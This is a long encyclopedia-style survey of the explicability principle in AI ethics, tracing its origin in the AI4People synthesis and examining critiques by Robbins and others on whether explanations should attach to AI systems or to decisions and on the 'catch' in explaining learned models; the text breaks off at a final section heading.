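# Critiques of the explicability principle for AI: explanation, justification and accountability

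## What the explicability principle asks for

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), the explicability principle holds that people should be able to understand how an AI system works, and that some person or organisation should answer for the way it works. Its supporters mostly have in mind systems that help to decide things about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, how long a prison sentence should be, or whether a brain scan shows a tumour. Much the same demand is also called "transparency", "explainability" or "intelligibility", and few lists of AI principles omit it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports that Jobin and colleagues surveyed ethics guidelines from around the world and found these ideas the most prominent.

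### How four principles became five

The name and the standard wording come from Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*. AI4People was a European initiative whose scientific committee, under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had the task of recommending policies for a "Good AI Society". Many bodies had already published principles for AI by then, so the committee decided to synthesise the existing lists instead of starting another. It took six documents:

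- the Asilomar AI Principles (2017), which came out of a conference held with the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI (2017)
- *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), from the engineering association IEEE
- a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies
- a five-point AI code from a committee of the UK House of Lords (2018)
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

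Together these contain 47 principles. A year later, in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) explained that the documents were chosen because each was recent, dealt with AI and society as a whole, and came from a reputable organisation of at least national scope. The count of 47 excludes five Asilomar principles on research and includes only three of the Partnership's eight tenets.

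The committee then compared the 47 with four principles commonly used in bioethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for medicine. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means doing no harm. Autonomy means respecting people's self-determination and choices, and justice means treating everyone fairly and equitably. A doctor who follows all four treats patients for their benefit, avoids injuring them, lets them refuse treatment and does not favour some patients over others when giving out scarce drugs.

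Most of the demands in the six documents fitted under these headings. The exception, which Floridi and colleagues found in all six, was that people should be able to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account. They explain its absence from bioethics by asking whether humanity, faced with AI, is the patient or the doctor. They answer that it depends on who one is, since a small group of people builds the technology and nearly everyone else lives with the results. Its workings are also often unintelligible to all but the most expert observers, and sometimes to them as well. (Another doctor can usually follow a doctor's reasoning, even if the patient can't.) So they added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility, an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"

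The evidence that all six bodies made this double demand is weaker than the synthesis suggests. Asilomar's term is "transparency", the House of Lords' is "intelligibility", and the Partnership's is "understandable and interpretable". For the European Group on Ethics, the 2018 paper gives "accountability" and the 2019 paper gives "transparency". Neither paper lists a term from Montreal. The six may well have shared one concern, but on these lists only the IEEE document uses both "transparency" and "accountability", so the pairing seems to come more from the synthesis than from the committee's sources.

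Floridi and colleagues present explicability as a support for the other four principles. They argue that to make AI beneficent and non-maleficent, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is actually doing. For autonomy, people must know how AI would act in their place so that they can choose sensibly which decisions to hand over to it. Justice requires that the people and organisations behind a system answer for a bad outcome, which in turn requires "some understanding of why this outcome arose".

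*Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (2025), which deals with household automation, still uses the two-part definition and calls explicability an "enabling principle". Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) had gone further in *From What to How*, writing that explicability is not, from the standpoint of moral philosophy, a moral principle like the other four. If explicability is a means, it can be criticised, unlike beneficence or justice, for failing to achieve its purpose or for achieving it less well than an alternative would.

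The reason given under justice matters most for what follows, because it makes accountability depend on intelligibility. Floridi and colleagues build the same dependence into their policy recommendations. In the fourth, they call for a framework that lets individuals obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". In the seventh, they call for a way to compensate people whom AI has wronged, with accountability clearly allocated to humans or organisations, and they expect any such scheme to rely on the framework in the fourth. The fourth recommendation is narrower than the principle, since it covers only systems that make "socially significant decisions".

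### One half at a time

Later statements of principle borrowed the idea but often treated its two parts separately. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), of which Floridi was a member, adopted all five principles in its *Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018, and a footnote credited Floridi and colleagues for the term "explicability". The draft glosses explicability as "Operate transparently", and most of the passage concerns systems that people can audit and comprehend, though one sentence adds that explicability also requires accountability measures. Accountability and transparency are separate items in the draft's list of ten practical requirements, and again among the seven requirements of the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text puts explanations suited to the audience under transparency,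 and audits and redress under accountability.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, likewise separates "transparency and explainability" (principle 1.3) from "accountability" (principle 1.5). Under principle 1.3, those who run an AI system should provide plain information on the factors or logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful", and should give people harmed by the output enough information to challenge it. When the OECD revised the text in 2024, it expanded the passage on traceability (records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system) and moved it to the accountability principle.

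Companies tended to speak of understanding. Robbins's *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the best-known philosophical attack on the principle, collects several examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in 2016 that AI must be transparent and that people should understand "how the technology sees and analyzes the world". In that passage, he did not mention who should answer for it. In its 2018 principles, Google promised "relevant explanations" and opportunities for feedback and appeal. This comes closer to contestability, which means that the subject of a decision can in practice challenge it and have it changed.

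Governments also differ on whether to list accountability separately from transparency. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review, reports that criteria from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan combine the two in one principle, while the other public bodies it covers list accountability separately. The review itself oddly defines accountability as ensuring that "a model can justify its decisions", which turns it back into a sort of intelligibility, with the model giving the account. The critics are concerned with accountability as a relation between people or organisations, in which someone must account for their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) stays closer to that sense. It treats accountability as related to explainability but broader, and spreads responsibility over developers, data providers,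 the organisations that deploy a system, its users and regulators.

The distinction between intelligibility and accountability matters because critics of the explicability principle mostly attack the demand for intelligibility. Robbins uses "explicability" to mean a requirement that an AI system produce an explanation of its decisions, which he says goes beyond stipulating that a particular human is responsible for them. A reader could accept everything he says and still believe that lenders, hospitals and courts must answer for the systems they use.

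If Floridi and colleagues are right that nobody can hold a lender to account without understanding why the outcome arose, an argument against intelligibility also damages accountability. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* notes that writers often treat explainability as a necessary condition of accountability. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* cites the view that transparency can support accountability but does not guarantee it. These claims are compatible, since a condition can be necessary without being enough.

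The principle's demands depend on how much understanding accountability requires. The 2018 paper calls for "some" understanding and the 2019 paper for "adequate" understanding. An investigator who finds that a bank trained its system on faulty records understands something about why the system made bad decisions, and perhaps enough to hold the bank responsible, even without being able to say why the system turned down a particular applicant.

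### Written rules and learned rules

The demand for intelligibility would cause little trouble if all programs were of the older, rule-based kind. A bank automating its lending, for example, could have its staff write rules, such as refusing a loan if the applicant's debts exceed a certain share of income. Anyone with the code could then read off the grounds for a refusal. Robbins calls these programs "good old-fashioned AI" and points out that they are limited by what their designers could think of. An unforeseen case may produce a terrible decision.

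Or the bank can use a learned model, a program that gets its way of deciding from data. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, set out the usual procedure. The bank gathers records of *n* past borrowers. For each borrower *i* there is a description *xᵢ* (debt history, occupation) and an outcome *yᵢ* (repaid or defaulted). The engineers choose a family of possible prediction rules, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. The computer then searches the family for the rule *h* with the smallest average loss on the records:

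(1/*n*) × [ ℓ(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*h*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*) ]

People choose the records, the family and the loss function, but nobody writes *h* itself. Nothing in the formula favors a rule that a loan officer could follow, so whether the chosen rule is readable depends on the family that the engineers let the computer search. Short decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions, are easy to read. A deep neural network, which passes an input through many layers of arithmetic, can contain millions of numbers, none of which need correspond to anything like "too much debt".

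A model can therefore be opaque even to its makers, who can inspect every number in it and record every step it takes. Such a record is the most basic of three levels of explanation that Kirat and colleagues distinguish. At the second level, an analyst shows how each step follows from the one before, as when engineers verify that a program meets its specification. The third level gives the ultimate reasons why this input led to this output. Kirat and colleagues write that "black boxes" become a problem at this level, because it is practically impossible to connect input and output logically. An opaque model, then, is a learned model whose outputs people cannot explain at the third level, even with full access to it. Not every learned model is opaque. Robbins writes of "machine learning" throughout, but he says in a note that he means deep learning, and much of his description would not apply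 to a short decision tree fitted to data.

### Opacity and secrecy

An applicant may be unable to find out why a bank refused her simply because the bank will not tell her. Robbins distinguishes this secrecy from opacity. With a rule-based program, the explanation is readily available to the company, and outsiders lack it only when the company sees no interest in revealing it. Robbins considers this problem very important but sets it aside, referring readers to Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society*.

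A court or regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. Kirat and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which a US federal judge considered that Houston's teachers could not exercise their right to due process without access to the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions of an algorithm that ranked them. Disclosure does much less against opacity. Even if a bank published a large neural network in full, the applicant, her lawyer or the bank's own engineers might still be unable to say why it turned her down.

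A system can be both secret and opaque. It is then hard to tell which one prevents an explanation, and a company with something to hide has a motive to blame complexity. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* explains that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Such material may be too technically complex to help anyone understand an outcome, which is a matter of opacity, and it may be subject to intellectual property rights, including trade secrets, which is a matter of secrecy.

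### What would count as an explanation

If the bank does want to answer the applicant, it could describe the system: what data the engineers used, how they tested it for bias, and how often it is right. Or it could explain this one refusal, for instance by telling her that her debts were too high for her income. Kirat and colleagues report the terms "global" and "local" for these two kinds of explanation. Robbins borrows "model-centric" and "subject-centric" from Edwards and Veale. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, summarised by the law firm Clifford Chance (2020), uses "process-based" and "outcome-based". The guidance also lists six ways of explaining a decision, including a "rationale explanation" and a "responsibility explanation", so both halves of explicability seem to appear there as types of explanation.

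Robbins argues that a description of the whole system may help a society decide whether to use it, but does not satisfy the principle. People want to know the considerations behind the particular decision, meaning the facts about the case that count for or against it, such as the applicant's debts. His example is a program that labels a convict high-risk. One could truthfully explain that the convict's data resembled data labeled high-risk in training, but this is true of every convict who gets the label and gives a judge nothing to check.

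A decision can be unacceptable even if the list of considerations behind it is correct. The explanation of how someone reached a decision can differ from its justification, meaning the reasons that make it acceptable. Robbins imagines a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. The move might be the best one available, and so justified, but the player's reason for it is useless as a guide to the next move.

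Writers also disagree about who should receive the explanation. Floridi and Cowls want AI to be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients and business customers. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* adds that generic or technical explanations may fail elderly people, children and neurodivergent users. Robbins thinks the explanation belongs first to the decision-maker, the person or organisation that uses the system's output, because an applicant would seldom know whether her debt-to-income ratio warranted a refusal. He accepts that decision subjects, the people whom decisions are about, should sometimes get an explanation for other reasons, such as contesting a mistake.

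Engineers can supply explanations in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output, or they can apply another method to an opaque model afterwards to account for what it did, which gives a post hoc explanation. Kirat and colleagues see risks in both. Post hoc analysis can produce meaningless correlations, and explanations built into a model can mislead out of context or conceal other explanations that its designers did not provide for. Morley and colleagues surveyed tools for putting AI ethics into practice and found a marked skew towards post hoc explanations. They suggest this is partly because interpreting an algorithm's decision looks like a mathematically tractable problem, which encourages people to seek a technical fix. An organisation that tries to satisfy the principle is therefore likely to use a post hoc tool,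 but it is disputed whether such tools identify a model's real grounds.

Some authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others contrast them. Kirat and colleagues knew of no general definition of explainability in European or French legislation.

### The three critiques

Robbins argues that the explicability principle wrongly ties the need for an explanation to the use of AI, when that need comes from a decision that can harm someone, whoever or whatever makes it. He also argues that people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If they know that, they could write a rule-based program and would not need a learned model.

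The remaining critique concerns accountability. One source, *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argues that explanations can undermine the accountability they are meant to serve by taking its place while nobody answers for the decision.

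## Whether the duty to explain attaches to AI systems or to decisions

Robbins objects to the claim that it is wrong to use an AI system that cannot explain its outputs. He has no objection to systems that can. Meteorologists might learn about the weather from a model that showed the grounds for its forecasts, and a chess player might improve if a program explained its moves. His first two arguments against the claim concern what the requirement to explain should apply to and how much it would cover.

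### The child who hits and the child who dances

When his daughter hits her brother, Robbins asks her why and expects an answer. When she suddenly starts to dance, he may ask why, but if she shrugs and says she doesn't know, he isn't angry with her. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from the hitting that all children should be "explicable". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People owe an explanation for an act that can harm someone, and owe none for a harmless act.
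2. The same person does both kinds of thing, so the need for an explanation comes from the act and not from the person.
3. This is equally true of machines, because the way someone or something reaches a decision does not change what is at stake in it.
4. The explicability principle requires explanations from AI systems as such.
5. So the principle puts the requirement in the wrong place. It belongs to decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

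He defines harm broadly, to include violations of rights. In his courtroom example, a police officer tells a judge that a convict is high-risk, and the judge asks for the grounds. The judge may accept the label if the officer reports that the woman threatened, while in custody, to do much more harm once she was free, but should reject it if he says that she is dark-skinned and looks menacing. The judge needs to know what the label is based on, whether it comes from an officer or a program.

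It is hard to deny that a harmful decision needs reasons whether a person or a machine makes it. Robbins's conclusion that the duty to explain attaches to decisions rather than to AI systems is less secure, because people do place requirements on decision-makers in advance. No country would appoint a judge who was incapable of giving reasons. Robbins could answer that a judge's job consists of decisions that need reasons, so the requirement on the judge comes from the requirement on those decisions. But the same answer works for many AI systems. A credit-scoring model only scores credit, so a requirement that the model be explicable covers the same cases as a requirement that credit decisions be explained.

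The distinction matters more with general-purpose language models, because one model may translate a menu for a tourist and rank job applicants for an employer. An explanation requirement attached to the model would treat both uses alike. On Robbins's view, only the ranking needs an explanation, which seems right.

A defender could also say that "explicable" means only "able to explain if somebody asks", just as a company need not account in public for everything it does but must be able to produce its records in court. The principle would then not demand an explanation of every harmless act, but developers would still have to build in the ability to explain, even for a program whose outputs nobody will ever need to question.

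### Harmless uses and checked uses

That cost is the subject of the second argument:

1. Many opaque models do work in which a mistake harms nobody, or in which someone checks the output before it can do harm.
2. In such work, the lack of an explanation wrongs nobody.
3. If all AI had to be explicable, developers would have to give up these models or replace them with weaker rule-based programs.
4. So a principle that covered all AI would sacrifice benefits without preventing harm.

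The simplest case is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017 without explaining any of its moves. The worst a bad move could have done was lose the game. Robbins also describes the models that banks use to detect card fraud. When a model flags a payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made it. False alarms annoy her, but she knows whether she made the payment and her answer settles the question, so Robbins thinks it is enough for the model to perform well compared with other methods.

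His medical example is a model that classifies a mole as malignant or not from a photograph. A "malignant" label leads to a biopsy, so a laboratory checks the model's classification before anyone treats the patient. He adds that dermatologists also make their first judgement by looking, and that nobody requires them to explain what a malignant mole looks like, which they find difficult. Another of his examples is a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a short and sympathetic summary of his argument, gives the example of web page translation, where readers want a good translation and don't need each word choice explained.

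The step about the principle's burden holds only if explanations are hard to provide. If a developer could satisfy the principle by easily attaching a post hoc tool to AlphaGo, the principle would not prevent anyone from playing Go with it. Robbins assumes that such tools fall short of what the principle requires, and that more explicable models are less powerful. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

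Robbins's examples also differ in how well they support him. Doctors do a biopsy only when the model classifies a mole as malignant. If it classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient goes home and nobody checks the mole until the cancer has had time to grow. The fraud model has the same gap, since the bank asks the customer only about payments the model flags. But she can find other fraudulent payments on her statement, and they don't endanger her life, so the risk is low, unlike in the mole case. Robbins also trusts the mole model because it outperforms dermatologists, but that argument rests on accuracy and would apply to high-risk uses too.

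The mole example also conflicts with Robbins's first argument, which holds that decisions capable of causing harm require an explanation and that anyone who can't give one is doing wrong. Misjudging a mole can cause serious harm, yet Robbins excuses both the doctor and the model from explaining their judgements. Either the possibility of harm is not the test for whether a decision requires an explanation, or dermatologists do wrong whenever they judge a mole by eye.

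Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sorts cases differently, by whether anyone can check an output independently. He can check his daughter's claim that she cleaned her room by looking, but when she says school was great, he can only ask what made it great. He classes a label on a mole with the clean room, because a biopsy can confirm it. He also counts moves in a game as checkable by their results. AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, which had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, looked strange or bad until the rest of the game showed how good it was. But when a hiring program calls someone a "good candidate", nobody can verify it. Even if the person does well in the job, someone the company rejected might have done better, and hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good.

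This test suits the mole case better than a test based on harm, because researchers can run a model on moles whose biopsy results they already have and count its missed cancers and false alarms. It works poorly for loans, because a bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but never whether those it refused would have, and the refused applicants are the ones with a complaint. Robbins now doubts that post hoc explanations have ethical value in any of these cases, even where the decisions cannot be checked, mainly because nobody can tell whether the explanations are accurate.

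### What the explanation is for

Whether a use of AI needs an explanation depends on what explanations are supposed to achieve. Robbins thinks an explanation should let someone check that the grounds for an output are neither unethical nor irrelevant. He finds it too narrow to say that explanations help people find out what went wrong, because people may not know that anything did. If a self-driving car swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, everyone can see that it crashed, and investigators will look for the cause so that they can prevent another crash. But an applicant whom a bank has wrongly refused may have no idea that there is anything to investigate.

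Robbins says this person gains "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it to demand that humans, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. In Robbins's version, a person has meaningful control over an algorithm's output if she can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Knowing the considerations behind the output lets her do this on good grounds. If she were merely named as responsible, she might have no such grounds.

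Other definitions of meaningful human control give explanation a smaller role. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that a system's decisions track human values and that people can trace responsibility for the outcomes to a human. A self-driving car could meet both conditions even if its driver could never understand a situation in time to intervene. Robbins claims that people implicitly rely on his definition when they require AI to be explicable, not that it is the best one.

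Robbins also relies on control to argue that the explanation should go to the user. He imagines a program that diagnoses a brain tumour and produces a heat map of the parts of the scan that contributed most to the diagnosis. The map would probably be useless to the patient, but the physician, who is responsible for the diagnosis, can compare it with accepted medical practice. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, agrees that users need explanations to stay in control, but objects that Robbins never justifies treating control as the only purpose of explanation. For Cheon, explanations also serve to warrant trust in a system, so decision subjects have a claim to them too.

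The appeal to control also fits the courtroom example better than the hitting example. The judge is about to rely on the officer's label and has to decide whether to accept it, so this example supports the demand for control over advice, whether from people or machines. A father who asks his daughter why she hit her brother wants her to answer for what she did; he isn't checking an output he is about to use. His question supports a demand for something closer to accountability, which no program can take on.

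### Whether anyone holds the view he attacks

The recommendation of Floridi and colleagues covers only systems that make "socially significant decisions", and Robbins quotes it. He grants that such principles were probably not meant to cover all AI, but he objects that, as written, they either apply to all AI or leave it unclear when they apply.

Robbins's argument about harmless uses works against a requirement that every AI decision be explainable, but few of the main documents contain that requirement. Some texts do go that far. The Public Voice, a coalition established by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says everyone has a right to know the basis of any AI decision "that concerns them", which seems to include a fraud alert on one's own card. The writer James Bridle wants every intelligent machine to be able to explain itself to humans. But the two Asilomar principles that Robbins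 cites cover only cases where a system causes harm and decisions in court. The European Commission's guidelines, published a few months before his article, say that the need for explicability depends heavily on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be.

He answers that once the drafters say clearly which decisions trigger the principle, they are "simply deciding what roles, tasks, and decisions require explanations", and the principle is no longer about artificial intelligence. On this view, adding the qualification means accepting his first argument.

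This does not seem to follow, because a rule can apply to a technology even when something else creates the need for the rule. Surgery creates the need for sterile instruments, but a rule that hospitals must sterilise them is still a rule about instruments. Similarly, a loan refusal may create the need for an explanation, but the principle restricts the sort of model banks and developers may use to make that decision. Robbins himself concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, which is a restriction on a technology even though the decision determines when it applies.

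Robbins's rule is also hard to distinguish from the qualified principle in practice. "A system that makes these decisions must be explicable" and "do not use an inexplicable system for these decisions" forbid the same things. They would differ only if no learned model could be both explicable and worth using for such decisions, and Robbins needs his further argument, the catch, to show that. By itself, the argument from the dancing child corrects the reasons people give for the principle but leaves most of its requirements in place.

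There is also a practical reason to address a rule to the people who build AI. Cheon distinguishes five roles: developers, users who make decisions with the system, "managing-users" who order it and oversee its use, decision subjects, and regulators. The duty to make a system explicable falls first on developers, because only they can do it directly, and then on managing-users and regulators, who have to make sure it is done. If a loan officer turns someone down, his manager can usually ask him why afterwards. If an opaque model turns someone down, the manager can get an answer only if someone arranged for one before the bank started using the model, and that person may work for another company. A requirement to explain the refusal therefore has to place some duty on the developer, and a principle for AI is one way to do that.

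### Who sorts low risk from high

Both Robbins and the defenders of a qualified principle need someone to say which decisions require explanations. Robbins admits that it would be "incredibly difficult" to show that a particular algorithm carries no risk, and that no one could claim their system is harmless without some standard of risk, but he doesn't propose one. OsloMet adds that a low-stakes decision can have later consequences for which someone should answer, and that people may disagree about whether a given decision needs an explanation.

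A program that sorts scans for a radiologist can affect patients even if it seems harmless. It moves the scans that look most urgent to the top of the list, and although the radiologist still reads all of them, the patients at the bottom wait longer. If the model regularly underrates the urgency of cases in one group, people in that group will wait longer, and some may be worse off for it.

Several philosophers agree that harmless uses need no explanation, but have concluded from cases like this that one can't judge how risky a system is without some explanation of how it works. If they are right, Robbins's proposal is circular, because people would need to understand a system to find out whether they need to understand it.

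The argument is less circular than it looks, since results can reveal harm too. A hospital can compare waiting times and outcomes between groups of patients without knowing why the model ranked any one scan where it did. The mole-screening model turned out to do badly on dark skin. Robbins points out that this was a failure of performance and had nothing to do with the model's considerations, since it did not count skin colour for or against a diagnosis. He compares it to a speaker who paces her talk well in rehearsal but rushes it in front of an audience. She never decided to speak badly, so asking for her reasons would not help.

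Testing is also limited, because people mostly find the failures they think to look for. In 2021, drivers learned that Tesla's driving software sometimes mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed the car down on the highway. Testers probably hadn't thought to check for this. Someone who wants to place a system in the low-risk group therefore needs a description of how its developers trained and tested it, rather than an explanation of each output, and needs to keep monitoring it in use.

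Cheon offers a narrower criterion than harm and is most concerned with systems that assess a person's capacities, character or other properties in a way that affects the person's life, as in sentencing, job interviews and predictive policing. Spam filters and voice assistants do not meet this criterion. It is easier to apply than a test of possible harm, but it leaves out some systems that matter, such as self-driving cars, which can kill people without assessing anyone's character. Cheon does not claim that it identifies every case that matters.

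### Whether scale or opacity makes AI a special case

The first argument assumes that whether a decision needs explaining doesn't depend on how it was made. One reason to doubt this is that a bank's model may apply the same bad consideration to every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only his own. But a written lending manual also governs every applicant at the bank, and nobody thinks that manuals need their own ethical principle. If a manual contains a bad rule, an auditor can read it.

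Opacity alone doesn't set AI apart either. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from what actually caused them, and much of medicine rests on impressions that doctors can't put into words. Sceptics argue that this leaves defenders of the principle with a dilemma. If every opaque decision-maker violates the principle, ordinary doctors violate it all the time, which few people would accept. If it applies only to AI, it looks like a double standard.

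One reply is that human decisions are less opaque than they seem. The philosopher Uwe Peters has argued that people who train in a profession absorb its norms, so they can decide for reasons they can't report. An observer who knows the doctors' training and their hospital's guidelines and habits may be able to say why they send certain patients home. A learned model hasn't absorbed professional norms in this way, so an observer can learn much less about its decisions from its surroundings.

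This helps with typical decisions, but not much with unusual ones. A hospital's norms may explain why its doctors generally treat a certain kind of patient in a certain way, without showing why one doctor sent a particular patient home. Robbins rejects a similar explanation when a program gives it, namely that the case resembled others with the same label. People and models seem to differ only in degree here.

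The better argument for treating AI differently combines scale and opacity. An opaque model can apply the same hidden consideration to everyone, and an auditor can't find it by reading the model as he could read a manual. That justifies examining such models more closely than individual loan officers. But it supports testing and auditing the whole system at least as much as explaining each loan refusal, so it doesn't restore the principle in the form Robbins criticizes.

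### Whether explicability is a principle at all

A parallel dispute concerns the rank of explicability among the principles of AI ethics. Morley, Floridi and colleagues had already set it apart from the other four. In *Explicability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2021), Ursin, Timmermann and Steger asked whether medicine needs it as a separate principle at all.

They chose radiology because AI was especially advanced there, with more than 80 algorithms already cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. A search of the medical database PubMed in October 2020 returned 97 results, from which they kept seven white papers and statements by radiological associations. All seven asked, at least implicitly, for explicability or something like it, and cited the opacity of the models as a reason. Their other reasons varied and included avoiding errors, justifying diagnoses and keeping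 patients' trust. The French radiologists took the strictest position, that a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use the algorithm, even for a second opinion.

Ursin and his co-authors argue that the four older principles already cover these reasons. Doctors need to understand a result to catch errors, which falls under doing good and avoiding harm. Patients need to understand it to give informed consent, which falls under autonomy. Justice gives patients a claim to hear why they were denied care, and to have the same chance as others to clear up their doubts.

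Ursin and his co-authors also see drawbacks in adding to the list of principles. Beauchamp and Childress base their four principles on a common morality that people everywhere are supposed to share, and a principle made for one technology would weaken that claim. Each added principle also dilutes the others and makes their interactions harder to follow. Lists have already grown to seven principles for public health, ten for global health nursing and sixteen for AI in nuclear medicine. Ursin and his co-authors would still keep the word "explicability", because it reminds doctors that they have to make a finding understandable to the patient and not merely disclose it.

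The seven documents show what radiologists want explanations for, but they are weaker evidence that the older principles suffice. None explicitly invokes the four principles. The only ethical frameworks Ursin and his co-authors found in them were the Asilomar principles and Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. So the derivation is their own, and it relies on duties particular to medicine. A doctor must obtain informed consent before treating a patient, but a bank has no equivalent duty before refusing a loan. Outside medicine, the argument has to rely more on justice and the avoidance of harm.

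Other philosophers make the argument for AI in general. They argue that every theory of justice requires at least treating like cases alike, and that we need some account of how a system works to know whether it does so. They say much the same about harm and autonomy. On this view, we need explicability to know whether people have respected the other principles, but it has no moral weight of its own. If a system for timing traffic lights did good and threatened none of those principles, its opacity would hardly be an objection to it. A hospital choosing between an accurate but opaque model and a less accurate but interpretable one would be weighing accuracy against whatever the explanation was meant to protect, perhaps the patient's ability to decide for herself, rather than against explicability itself.

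Defenders reply that this demands too much of a principle. In the early version of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, the four principles sat at a middle level, between moral theories and particular rules. They had authority because people with rival theories could accept them. Explicability could be justified in the same way, as an "enabling" principle that ranks below the other four and makes it possible to apply them. Joseph DeMarco's "mutuality principle" of 2005, which requires people to act so that basic moral values support one another instead of conflicting, is a precedent. It is a principle about the other principles, and DeMarco argued that one can't derive it from them.

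The weak point of this reply is its supporters' claim that any plausible moral theory would condemn a professional who uses a tool she knows she can't understand. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and few people condemn them for it. Cheon uses this example and holds that such a drug needs no explanation if tests have shown it to be safe and effective and people know when to take it and when not to. Rival moral theories would seem to agree only that professionals must know when their tools work and when they fail, which requires much less than explicability.

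Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness in medicine, for instance in direct contact between patients and physicians. This argument does not depend on whether explicability is a principle in its own right, so someone who derives explicability from those other principles could accept all of it.

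Cheon proposes that explicability is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Most people regard the four principles of bioethics the same way. On this view, people ought to make learning algorithms explicable when they apply them in morally significant situations, and may depart from this only for good reasons, which could include greater accuracy in medical diagnosis or speed in an emergency. A full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal sensitive facts about an applicant. A simple, readable model might rely on variables that correlate closely with race or gender, in which case making the system more explicable would make it less fair. According to Cheon, whether any such trade-off is legitimate depends on whether the people it affects accept it.

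The argument about harmless uses does not apply to this version, because no duty arises for a program that plays Go. This version does little to establish how much weight the duty carries, and Cheon leaves conflicts to be settled case by case, so a hospital or a bank could claim every time that accuracy comes first. But treating explicability as a duty in its own right does change who has to make the argument, because a bank that wants to use an opaque model for loans must then justify doing without explanations. If explicability only followed from other principles, an applicant who wanted an explanation would first have to show which of them the bank would otherwise violate, and she might find that difficult without knowing how the model works.

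## The catch in demanding explanations from learned models

Robbins's third argument is about the large class of decisions left over from his first two, such as loans and prison sentences, which he agrees people should have to explain. He supposes that engineers build a learned model that is as accurate as an opaque one and also gives the considerations behind each decision. Even then, he argues, a bank or a court would gain nothing, because anyone able to use the explanations could have done without the model. He names the problem after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which the air force will excuse an airman from bombing missions if he is insane and asks to stop, but treats the request as proof that he is sane.

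The argument has four steps:

1. Where a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check the considerations behind the model's output.
2. She can check them only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for that decision.
3. If she knows that, someone can write those considerations into a rule-based program.
4. So nobody needs the learned model for that decision.

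### A bad and a good reason for a loan decision

In his main example, a bank has an explainable version of its loan model, which cost millions to develop. He doubts that anyone could build one without losing accuracy, but assumes it is possible for the sake of argument. The model turns down one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It evidently learned this from records of lenders often refusing such people, and a loan officer who reads the explanation can see that the refusal should be overturned. The model accepts another applicant because her debts are low compared with her savings and her income is high compared with her rent. The officer considers these factors relevant and approves the loan.

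She can tell the good explanation from the bad one only because she already knows that debts, savings, income and rent matter to a loan and that height and skin colour don't. But then, the argument goes, the bank could have written the good considerations into a program and left the bad ones out. Robbins returned to the subject in 2025 and sketched such a program. It approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, approves anyone who earns more than 3,000 and has no debts, and refuses everybody else. He admits that these rules are too crude and that real ones would need many more branches, but anyone could trace the path that led to a refusal.

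He contrasts the loan with a model that paints a modern picture and explains every brushstroke. Modern painting has no agreed list of considerations that justify a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanations to accept or reject one. A painter might still learn something from them.

### What an applicant can check

The first step assumes that an explanation is for judging the model's reasons, but people also use explanations to check facts. Suppose a woman who was refused a loan learns that the bank's model counted 40,000 euros of debt against her, when she owes 4,000. She can challenge the refusal without knowing how much debt a bank should tolerate. Or she may learn that she would have got the loan if she had paid off her credit card, and can then do so and apply again. Neither use requires her to know which considerations are acceptable, so the second step doesn't apply to her and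 the catch doesn't arise.

Robbins calls such uses "actionable recourse" and sets them aside because he thinks the principle exists to give the decision-maker control. If explanations also have other purposes, as Cheon thinks, the catch is at most an objection to one reason for demanding them. That reason is still important, because an applicant who corrects her debts does not learn from this whether the bank also counted her height.

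### Reasons nobody had thought of

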